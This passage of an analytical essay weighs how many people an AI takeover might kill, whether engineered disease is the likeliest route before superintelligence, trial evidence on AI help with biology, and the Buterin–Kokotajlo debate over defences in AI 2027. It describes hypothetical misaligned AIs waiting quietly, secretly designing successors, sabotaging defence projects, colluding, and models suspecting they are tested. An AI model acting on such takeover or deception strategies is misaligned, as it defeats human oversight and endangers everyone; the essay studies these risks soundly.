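| An active desire to kill people | 4% |

Industrial expansion is the largest item because Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone by default. AIs with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. But they would need only a very weak reason to spare us. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. An AI that expected to use the resources of many galaxies would lose less than a billionth of what it would eventually have. Even if it kept people alive, it might still wreck the Earth and house them in some kind of shelter.

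He gives two reasons why an AI might keep people alive anyway. It might care slightly about them because of how its developers trained it. Or someone else, such as aliens it met later, might reward it for keeping them alive. This second reason includes "acausal" trade, in which parties who can't communicate each do what the other would want because they can predict each other's reasoning.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive of this kind, and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying the two gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. After adjusting for the chance of a stronger motive and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including the 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

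Several commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought this was too optimistic. One pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might likewise always find something it would rather do with the resources.

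Greenblatt answered that he meant the kind of caring that makes someone give up a small share of what they have, however rich they are. He said even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That is true of people, but his critics saw little reason to expect AIs to resemble us in this respect. One reader put the chance that an AI would have any of these motives at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%.

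He later became somewhat more pessimistic. He put the chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough at about 35%, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%.

These figures depend on guesses about alien traders and the values of minds that don't exist, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The more useful result is that a takeover doesn't automatically lead to extinction, because killing everyone and sparing everyone might both take very little of a victorious AI's resources. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, another writer similarly thought that the chance of a takeover causing billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%.

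Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, so the population that shrank by 5% a year wouldn't qualify. He also counts some people as dead if an AI changes them drastically or copies their minds into a computer without consent.

More importantly, Greenblatt excludes cases where AIs gain power by trading with people and mostly keeping their side of the deals, so his estimate would leave out much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. His argument that keeping humans alive takes few resources is also weaker in those cases. It takes a small share of the universe's resources but a substantial share of the Earth's. An AI with no rivals could wait, but AIs competing for the same land and energy might each fall behind by sparing any for people. Greenblatt himself lists such a race among the situations where a small motive to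 spare people wouldn't be enough.

### How many deaths a takeover needs

If an AI aims first for control, a weapon only has to break human resistance. A disease that killed 30% of people might do that, though it would leave nearly six billion alive. This makes disease more dangerous than RAND's test suggests, because a disease that didn't kill everyone could still lead to extinction by giving an AI control.

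An AI might also take control without killing many people. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. This wouldn't have to involve a war, because the threat of using a weapon may be enough if the weapon still works when everyone knows about it. If a weapon works only while it is secret, its owner has to use it to gain anything, so Pimpale expects secret weapons to do more harm. An AI in hiding would probably depend more on secret weapons than a government would.

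Greenblatt compares a takeover to a coup. Coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and he thinks avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could build power quietly. It might also want human allies for a while. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the AIs kill people at the end, but Greenblatt thinks this made almost no difference to their chance of taking over.

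His critics replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and usually need to trade with other countries, while an AI might need neither. One critic thought that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missile strikes, sabotage or a rival AI. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, it could remove most of these dangers by releasing an engineered disease. This seems the best argument that a takeover would involve mass death, but it applies only after the AI can do without human workers.

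Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He doubts that people would let an AI boil the oceans without a desperate fight, and that fight would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He gives an overall chance of 29% to extinction or an AI keeping a tiny remnant of humanity in something like a zoo, 8% to an AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. From these figures he concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average.

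The 89% matches the average obtained by counting the first two groups as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the middle group. It therefore seems to exclude takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people, the bloodless kind that Greenblatt thinks possible. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to about 70%. Levin still makes a good point that people would fight back, which makes a takeover with few deaths less likely unless the AI wins before anyone knows there is a fight.

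The value of closing the disease route then depends on how much disease helps an AI gain control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile AI has a 40% chance of taking over if it can use disease and 30% if it can't, and that extinction follows a quarter of takeovers. Closing the disease route would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 7.5%. If the AI's chance without disease were only 5%, closing the route would lower the risk to about 1.3%, even if the disease could never have killed everyone.

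Greenblatt thinks that a weaker AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would find it harder to ensure victory otherwise. He adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

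## Whether engineered disease is the likeliest route before superintelligence

If AI stays close to human level for decades, arguments about what a superintelligence could do won't tell us much about those decades. A hostile AI would have to work with roughly the technology that people already have. titotal thinks disease would then be the only route to extinction with "any decent chance of working in the short or medium term". His case looks like this as a list of premises:

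1. Biotechnology already exists, and its effects have proved devastating.
2. An AI would struggle to start a nuclear war, because several people have to cooperate in a launch.
3. Nanotechnology is at least 60 years away and may be impossible.
4. There will be no intelligence explosion to bring such technologies forward.
5. So disease is the only route to extinction that has a decent chance of working soon.

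titotal reaches his conclusion by ruling out alternatives, so it depends on whether he has ruled out enough of them. He deals with nuclear war and nanotechnology but not with RAND's scenario of heating the planet. That gap probably doesn't hurt his case much, since an AI of human ability would find it very hard to run an enormous chemical industry in secret. A more serious omission is that an AI might take control first. Karnofsky's account of how AIs could defeat humanity assumes only human-level intelligence, and AIs that won in that way could cause extinction slowly without any disease.

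### The record of disease and the nuclear alternative

Deliberate biological attacks have killed far fewer people than diseases spread unintentionally. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, and most of the people who brought European diseases to the Americas did so by accident. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, a series of letters containing anthrax in 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

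This record supports the claim that a disease could kill an enormous number of people, but it gives much less support to the claim that an attacker could design one to do so. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, said in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that past attempts to make biological weapons often failed because the people involved lacked expertise. If he is right, the record could become a poor guide to future attempts once anyone can consult an AI with that expertise.

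titotal argued that only a few countries have enough nuclear warheads for a large exchange, and that all of them rely on people to launch. Another forum user suggested that an AI might persuade those people or impersonate their commander. titotal replied that governments have many procedures for checking that an order is genuine, and that officers might disobey even a president whose order seemed insane.

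He thought a false alarm was more plausible. In 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that American missiles were on their way and correctly judged it to be an error. If an AI could produce a convincing false alarm, requiring several people to agree to a launch would offer less protection, because the same alarm might convince them all. titotal said he was open to persuasion about this. But even if an AI could easily start a nuclear war, one fought with today's weapons would probably leave survivors.

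### The likeliest route may still be unlikely

Manheim rejected titotal's conclusion even for the near term. He wrote that it isn't clear any engineered disease could kill everyone if people fought back, let alone that an AI of roughly human ability could find one.

He thinks it is very hard to make a biological weapon, and harder still to make one significantly worse than past diseases and weapons. He expected the AI available before AGI to be mostly unhelpful with the bottlenecks in such projects, and to speed up defensive technologies too. He found it very implausible that anyone would use this AI to find something ten times worse than natural diseases.

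Manheim allowed one exception, which was that an adversary with tremendous resources might cause extinction by combining disease with other kinds of attack. He doubted such a group exists. He also thought solving biological risk probably wouldn't remove this danger, because the adversary could exploit other weaknesses.

If Manheim is right, engineered disease could cause a catastrophe in the near term, but not extinction. That is still a very good reason to worry about it, since a disease that killed 10% of people would kill about 830 million.

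titotal and Manheim could both be mostly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disease has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction before superintelligence arrives, and that all the other routes add another 0.1%. Disease would then make up five-sixths of the near-term risk, but the total would be only 0.6%. titotal's phrase "decent chance" suggests that he thinks disease is more dangerous than this, and on that point the two really do disagree.

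One forum user pressed Manheim on what his view implies. If only a massively scaled-up superintelligence could cause extinction, and such a superintelligence is impossible, then AI poses no extinction risk in the near term. That seems to follow, so someone who shares Manheim's doubts about disease and titotal's doubts about superintelligence should expect very little extinction risk from AI by any route, unless AIs of human ability could take over first.

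By February 2026, Manheim sounded less sure about the timing. Transformer asked experts about a lethal, highly contagious disease designed to spread unnoticed, and they doubted that even the world's most brilliant virologists could make one with the AI of the time. But Manheim said he wasn't sure how far away such a disease was, and called that "very, very worrying".

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) says, like Manheim, that people currently have almost no ability to cause extinction with disease, but argues that AI could change this. It predicts that humanity would gain the necessary knowledge within a hundred years without AI, so if AI produced a century of progress in a decade, someone might be able to do it by 2036. This could happen even if every AI refused to help with weapons, because AI would still speed up biology in general.

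A commenter objected that the essay assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the means of managing its dangers. The essay says the balance between attack and defence doesn't matter to its argument, because better knowledge will raise the ability to cause extinction above zero whatever that balance is. This is correct but shows very little, because a risk of one in a million is also above zero, and how far the risk rises depends a lot on how good the defences are.

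Another commenter thought that governments may have had the ability for decades, and that none has used it because no government wants the world to end. If so, more knowledge would matter mainly because it might reach small groups that do. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says that several people who work on biological risk pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. But very few groups like it have existed.

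### What novices could do with AI in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do biology comes from a randomised trial in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave all of them access to the internet, and gave 77 of them large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as well.

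Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus. Staff taught them safety but not laboratory methods. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their filters for dangerous requests were switched off, so those filters can't explain the result.

Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with LLMs found them less useful as the weeks went by.

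So few people in either group succeeded that this result doesn't show the LLMs were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

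The partial results look better for the LLMs. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that LLMs made success less likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and those users.

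One explanation for the main result is that laboratory work takes practical skill that nobody can get from a chatbot. Another is that the LLMs often gave wrong advice, which researchers from SecureBio and RAND found when they went through the participants' conversations and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026).

They looked closely at one task that began with choices people could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as getting past the first choice. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the practical part was about 41%, not 21%.

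The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might have helped the others less. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, which suggests a new trial could find a larger benefit. Nobody seems to have published such a trial yet.

Even a large benefit would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The trial left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did separate tasks instead of a whole project. Someone who can reproduce a virus is still very far from being able to create a disease worse than any in nature and spread it to people who are trying to avoid it. A hostile AI also wouldn't have to rely on novices, since it could try to hire or deceive trained biologists. The trial is better evidence about the risk of a lone amateur deliberately causing an outbreak.

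### Tests at a computer

Test scores are more alarming than the trial's results. In the Virology Capabilities Test, test-takers work out what has probably gone wrong in an experiment, and the answers are hard to find online. TIME reported in April 2025 that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

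In METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers recalls that o3 beat 94% of virologists on the test, but that nobody knew how much this would help a novice in a laboratory. Participants in the trial had access to o3 but did no better on the main measure. An expert can spot a bad answer or ask a better follow-up question, which a novice often can't. So a high score on this test doesn't reliably predict how much help a beginner will get.

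Novices do gain a lot when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, found that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. But on a virology test with long written answers, people with LLMs did no better than those without.

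Manheim doubts that AI could find a disease far worse than anything in nature, which would take original research. A better test of an AI's ability to do such research is whether it can choose the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to make a decision. They then compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's.

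The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. After a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so their weakness may be judgement, which developers might be able to improve quickly. The test is small, each agent tried each task once, and the laboratory's own decision may not always have been the best. But the result fits Manheim's view that AI near human level wouldn't make biology easy.

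Specialised biological models may matter more than chatbots. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that AI had helped design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that kill bacteria. These viruses don't attack people, but they show that AI can help produce viruses that never existed in nature, which is one of the things titotal's argument requires.

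Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, described the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk as relatively limited, according to a summary of *New York Times* reporting on the Greek site enikos.gr. He thought this could change as specialised models improve. Hooker and her co-authors reviewed the research in 2025, called it young and often speculative, and concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk.

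### What the companies have concluded

AI companies also test their own models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic released its most capable model of June 2026 in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk biology, while Claude Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources, but judged that the model hadn't reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

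It reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to write plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan from any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model made subtle errors of judgement throughout and overestimated how original its ideas were.

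thezvi agreed that the model hadn't reached the threshold but asked what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. It is a good question, because a company that never says in advance what would count can always find that the latest small improvement isn't enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so the judgements in June and November may not have used the same standard.

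The tests could also be misleading because the model sometimes suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real situations harder to predict.

In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, Transformer reported. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is much weaker than having shown it. The companies also set their thresholds to catch serious harm far short of extinction, so a model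 could cross all of them while the chance of a disease that kills everyone stayed close to zero.

There is now some evidence that skilled people are seeking this kind of help. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). According to the Greek summary, some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. This fits the view of most experts who spoke to Transformer that sophisticated attackers are more worrying than novices. But a state that wants a weapon normally wants its own people to survive, so its programme would be unlikely to aim at extinction.

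Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he expected a dramatic moment for AI and biology within a year, and potentially a society-wide biological weapons incident. Such an incident would be a catastrophe caused by people.

titotal's scenario has an AI as the attacker, and here there is almost nothing to report. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, says that no public evidence shows an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen on its own. Many novel dangers have no track record until they happen, so this is only weak evidence that such an attack is unlikely.

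### Which column a pandemic caused by AI belongs in

Several forecasts give separate figures for AI and engineered pandemics, and people often compare the two as if they were different dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years, and warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

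In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, about extinction by 2100. It published the results in 2023. The most recent pair of figures here is Ajeya's, from October 2025.

| Forecast | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemic or biology |
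| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | about 3% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| Ajeya, 2025 | Existential risk | 20–30% | 1–3% |

All four rate AI as the greater danger, about three times greater for Ord and the experts and 38 times greater for the superforecasters. This doesn't refute titotal, because the figures have the same problem as the Metaculus ones. A pandemic caused by a misaligned AI could be counted in either column or both.

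Ord's category is "unaligned artificial intelligence", so a pandemic made by such an AI would naturally belong there, while one made by terrorists using a chatbot would count as an engineered pandemic. Under that rule, his figure for pandemics would be the same whether all or none of the AI extinctions in his 10% involved disease. If he had counted AI-made pandemics in both categories, they could make up at most a third of his AI risk, because his figure for pandemics is a third of his figure for AI.

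When a reader asked Ajeya whether her biology figure included catastrophes that involved AI, she guessed that it included people misusing AI. She was relying mostly on a colleague for the number and wasn't certain what it covered. Her biology figure is therefore the wrong one for estimating how much of the danger from a misaligned AI involves disease.

To test titotal's claim, forecasters would need to say who caused each imagined extinction and how most people died, and give separate figures for the years before and after superintelligence. The estimates above cover most of a century or give no date, and anyone who expects superintelligence by 2050 will have put much of their AI risk after it arrives. titotal's claim could therefore be right for every year before superintelligence and have little effect on the total estimate.

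### How long the period before superintelligence lasts

In titotal's view, disease could remain the main danger for a very long time, but someone who expects superintelligence soon would think this period lasts only a few years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that disease has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in each year before superintelligence, that nothing else can cause extinction in that period, and that superintelligence then brings a 10% chance of extinction by any route. If the period lasts 5 years, the disease risk before superintelligence is about 0.5%, roughly a twentieth of the total extinction risk. If it lasts 50 years, that disease risk is about 4.9%, or about a third of the total.

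The yearly risk probably wouldn't be constant. If it started near zero and rose steadily as biology advanced, halving the time before superintelligence would cut the total risk to about a quarter. But that time might be short because AI was making research much faster, in which case dangerous biological knowledge would arrive sooner too.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that a short period before superintelligence leaves less time for someone to use an engineered disease, but also less time to make sure that the superintelligence isn't misaligned. People who expect slow progress tend to worry less about an AI takeover, and by this argument they should worry more about disease. titotal's position fits that pattern.

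Evidence from 2026 points to fast progress in AI research but leaves the arrival date of superintelligence very uncertain. METR estimated in the autumn that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, according to thezvi. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. It also delayed training its next generation of models from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported. In July, the Metaculus community's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, which used a more demanding definition, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Superintelligence might follow within months or take decades more.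 If the Metaculus forecast is right and superintelligence follows soon after, titotal's claim would cover less than ten years, while on the experts' date it would cover more than twenty.

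## What defences against disease would change

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a fictional forecast. In one of its two endings, an AI wipes out humanity with engineered diseases. In July, Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, argued that air filters, lamps, sensors and fast treatments would make such a complete victory unlikely. Kokotajlo and several other researchers replied, and their exchange with him is the most direct debate so far about how much these defences would help against a superintelligence.

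### How the story ends

The endings split in autumn 2027, when staff at OpenBrain, the story's leading American AI company, find signs that their best AI is misaligned. The company slows down in one ending, but in the other, the race ending, it carries on because a Chinese company is only a few months behind.

The AI then secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals. By December the successor is a superintelligence, and powerful officials have started to rely on its advice. That month is probably people's last real chance to keep control. Over the next two years, AIs run new industrial zones that produce a million robots a month, and the armed forces of both countries put AIs in charge of more and more. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange what looks to humans like a peace deal. A single AI called Consensus-1 replaces both and pursues a compromise between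 their goals.

Consensus-1 waits a long time before it attacks, to be sure of winning. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why one of its predecessors is similarly patient. Such an AI loses very little by expanding into space a few years later, while a risky move might let people stop it for good.

In mid-2030, the AI releases a dozen diseases because people are in the way of the factories. The diseases spread unnoticed and then kill most people within hours. Drones kill the few who survive in bunkers and submarines.

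By the time Consensus-1 uses disease, humans have been out of power for about two and a half years. The AI has captured governments and the media, and everyone knows that humans would lose a fight. It hardly needs disease to kill them. If all twelve diseases had failed, it would still have had its drones and as much time as it liked. Defences against disease could save people only if they mattered earlier in the scenario, or if the scenario is wrong about how completely one AI would be in charge. Buterin mostly argues that it is wrong about the AI's control.

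### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin had been promoting defences since late 2023, when he wrote an essay on what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten. In 2024 he told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9%. He also worried that people would prevent this by giving all the power to one organisation, which could become an inescapable tyranny. Better defences appeal to him partly because they don't require anyone to rule the world. The idea has had some practical effect, since the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies that build defensive technology.

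In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts the story's pace of progress for the sake of argument, though he expects it to be slower. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. In the story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks a world capable of that could also protect itself from infections.

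He starts with technologies already under development. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could remove or disable germs in indoor air. Sensors could detect infections within hours and identify unfamiliar viruses in the environment. Doctors might also find ways to strengthen the immune system in general, before knowing which disease was coming.

Buterin combines rough figures for the three. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. R0 is the number of people whom each infected person would infect, on average, if nobody were immune. With all three defences in place, the number becomes:

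R = R0 / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R0 / 18

An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18. If its R0 is 15, the defences bring R down to 0.83, so an outbreak dies out.

Buterin gives the overall reduction as perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, "even measles". That is true only towards the top of his range, because if the defences divided transmission by 10, each measles case would still lead to 1.5 others. If the sensors failed to recognise a new disease as contagious as measles, only the other two factors would remain, and each case would lead to 2.5 others. Buterin cites no studies for the three factors, and they depend on nearly every building having the equipment. The defences could still be useful without stopping measles. The original strain of COVID-19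 had an R0 of around 3, so his figure for cleaner air would have been enough by itself to stop it.

He expects sensors to matter even more in the story's ending, because the AI's plan depends on infecting almost everyone before anybody notices. He also thinks the equipment could be in place by 2030, because if the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second-strongest should be able to install lamps and filters. He imagines that people could later wear a device that makes a treatment on the spot for whatever they have caught.

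Buterin calls an all-out biological war with an AI extremely dangerous whatever we do, and admits that his argument doesn't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. But he argues that defences wouldn't have to stop an attack completely to be useful. An AI that already had a comfortable position might decide not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part.

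### Three conditions and what he would do about them

Buterin names three conditions for these defences to work:

- Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control them all.
- The hostile AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once.
- It must not control what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody wants defences.

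He thinks the first could go either way, depending on choices governments make in the next few years. He admits that he is more optimistic about the second than most security experts. He expects that software developers will eventually use AI to find the flaws in critical programs before releasing them, leaving attackers with nothing to exploit. His evidence includes a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this comes from an AI-written survey, so it deserves little weight. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 shows that attackers can still do very well. It doesn't refute his prediction, which is about the eventual outcome, but a hostile AI might act long before then.

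On persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that warns them about manipulation. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for scams and rumours. Protecting politicians, officials and engineers might be enough at first, since they would make the crucial decisions.

This part of his argument works only if all three conditions hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be only 34%. They probably aren't independent, because all three would be easier to meet in a world with many separate centres of power. But for the same reason, they might all fail together in a world with one dominant AI.

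Many people who disagree with Buterin about defence would welcome much of his policy advice. He would slow the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced computer chips, because he thinks ten years of preparation is safer than three. He also supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. He disagrees mainly with people who want one well-meaning company or country to win the race. He argues that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead, so he is more sympathetic to openly released models and worries about American companies racing to beat China. He also prefers defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that try to track down every attacker, since a powerful AI could take over a global surveillance system and use it against people.

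His own list of inventions illustrates this last worry. A ceiling filter can't do much harm whoever controls it, but a device that can put new substances into everyone's blood is only as safe as its software, so it would need far better security.

### Whether an aligned rival could keep up

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could, with careful preparation, foil any particular strategy, including one based on disease. He also suspected that real events would be messier than the AI 2027 story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple to save space.

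But he expected no such rival to exist, because he thought the leading companies would have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by 2028. Even a rival six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the lead, but at least one of them would need to have an aligned AI. He expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

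Tom Davidson, who also researches AI takeovers, replied that six months might not matter much, because both a takeover and large-scale construction would take years. The story's dates support him. Two and a half years pass between the first superintelligence and the killing, so an aligned rival six months behind would have had two years to install equipment. If a takeover needed only a few weeks of preparation, a rival six months behind would be too late.

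The delay could also come to matter more. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI improves at a steady exponential rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead turns into a large one. Suppose AI capability, on some measure, doubles every three months. An AI with a six-month lead is then 4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Whether defence can keep up depends a lot on whether growth stays steady or keeps speeding up, and in 2024 Buterin doubted that competing AIs would stay close in capability.

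In the story, though, the leading AI does have a close rival. The Chinese AI is about three months behind in November 2027, but it is also misaligned and makes a deal with the leading AI. People in AI 2027 die because no powerful AI is on their side, and a shorter gap between the companies wouldn't have changed that. Davidson concluded that we should be happier about a world where only one of several companies solves alignment, and more reluctant to merge them all into a single project.

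Kokotajlo agreed that defences might prevent a single attack that killed everyone, but he didn't think they would prevent the AI from winning a war. Even if France had secure power stations and computer networks, it would have to defeat an army of robots built by the combined industries of America and China. This seems the hardest of his objections to answer, because it doesn't depend on the AI finding a way round the filters.

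### Asking a hostile AI for filters

If the most capable AIs were misaligned, people would be relying on hostile systems to design their defences. Kokotajlo thought such an AI would publicly fund many protective projects while neglecting the few that could stop it. Davidson doubted that it could do this without risk to itself. If people noticed that it had missed an idea it should have had, they might retrain it and perhaps remove its hostile goals.

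Davidson suggested that a company wanting good defences could test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising projects and asking human experts to make their own list separately. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the AI was holding back.

Kokotajlo answered that OpenAI could do much more to prevent a few people from gaining enormous power through AI, and that experts could easily list measures it hasn't taken. Nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions, he argued, because reasonable people disagree about which measures are worthwhile. He expected OpenBrain's employees to have the same trouble with their AI. Some would conclude that it was evil, but they wouldn't be able to convince the rest.

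Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison understated the employees' power. A few charities complaining about OpenAI would achieve little, but most of civil society and the American government acting together would have a substantial effect, and a company united against its own AI would be more like the second case. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining that the company's leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior staff feared it. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

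So they mostly disagreed about how suspicious people would be. The test also works better for some defences than for others. Anyone with simple instruments can measure how many particles a filter removes, and people already know they want filters. It would be much harder to tell whether an AI was doing its best on a treatment that no human scientist understood. The safest approach is to build the simple defences before there is an AI that might try to sabotage them.

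Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would do this. In a comment he made before reading Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some chatbot users develop. He added that even COVID-19 hadn't led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. This is a fair point about how people behave, but it doesn't show that the defences would fail if someone paid for them. It also leaves out the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed within a year. Those vaccines came after the disaster had started, though, and the attack in the story leaves no time to develop one.

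### When several AIs are hostile

Finnveden thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the gains rather than keep each other in check.

Another commenter, GideonF, doubted this because one of the AIs might do better by siding with people, who could offer it, say, 80% of everything instead of the third it would get by sharing with two other AIs. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't hold a superintelligence to such a bargain, and that it would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful.

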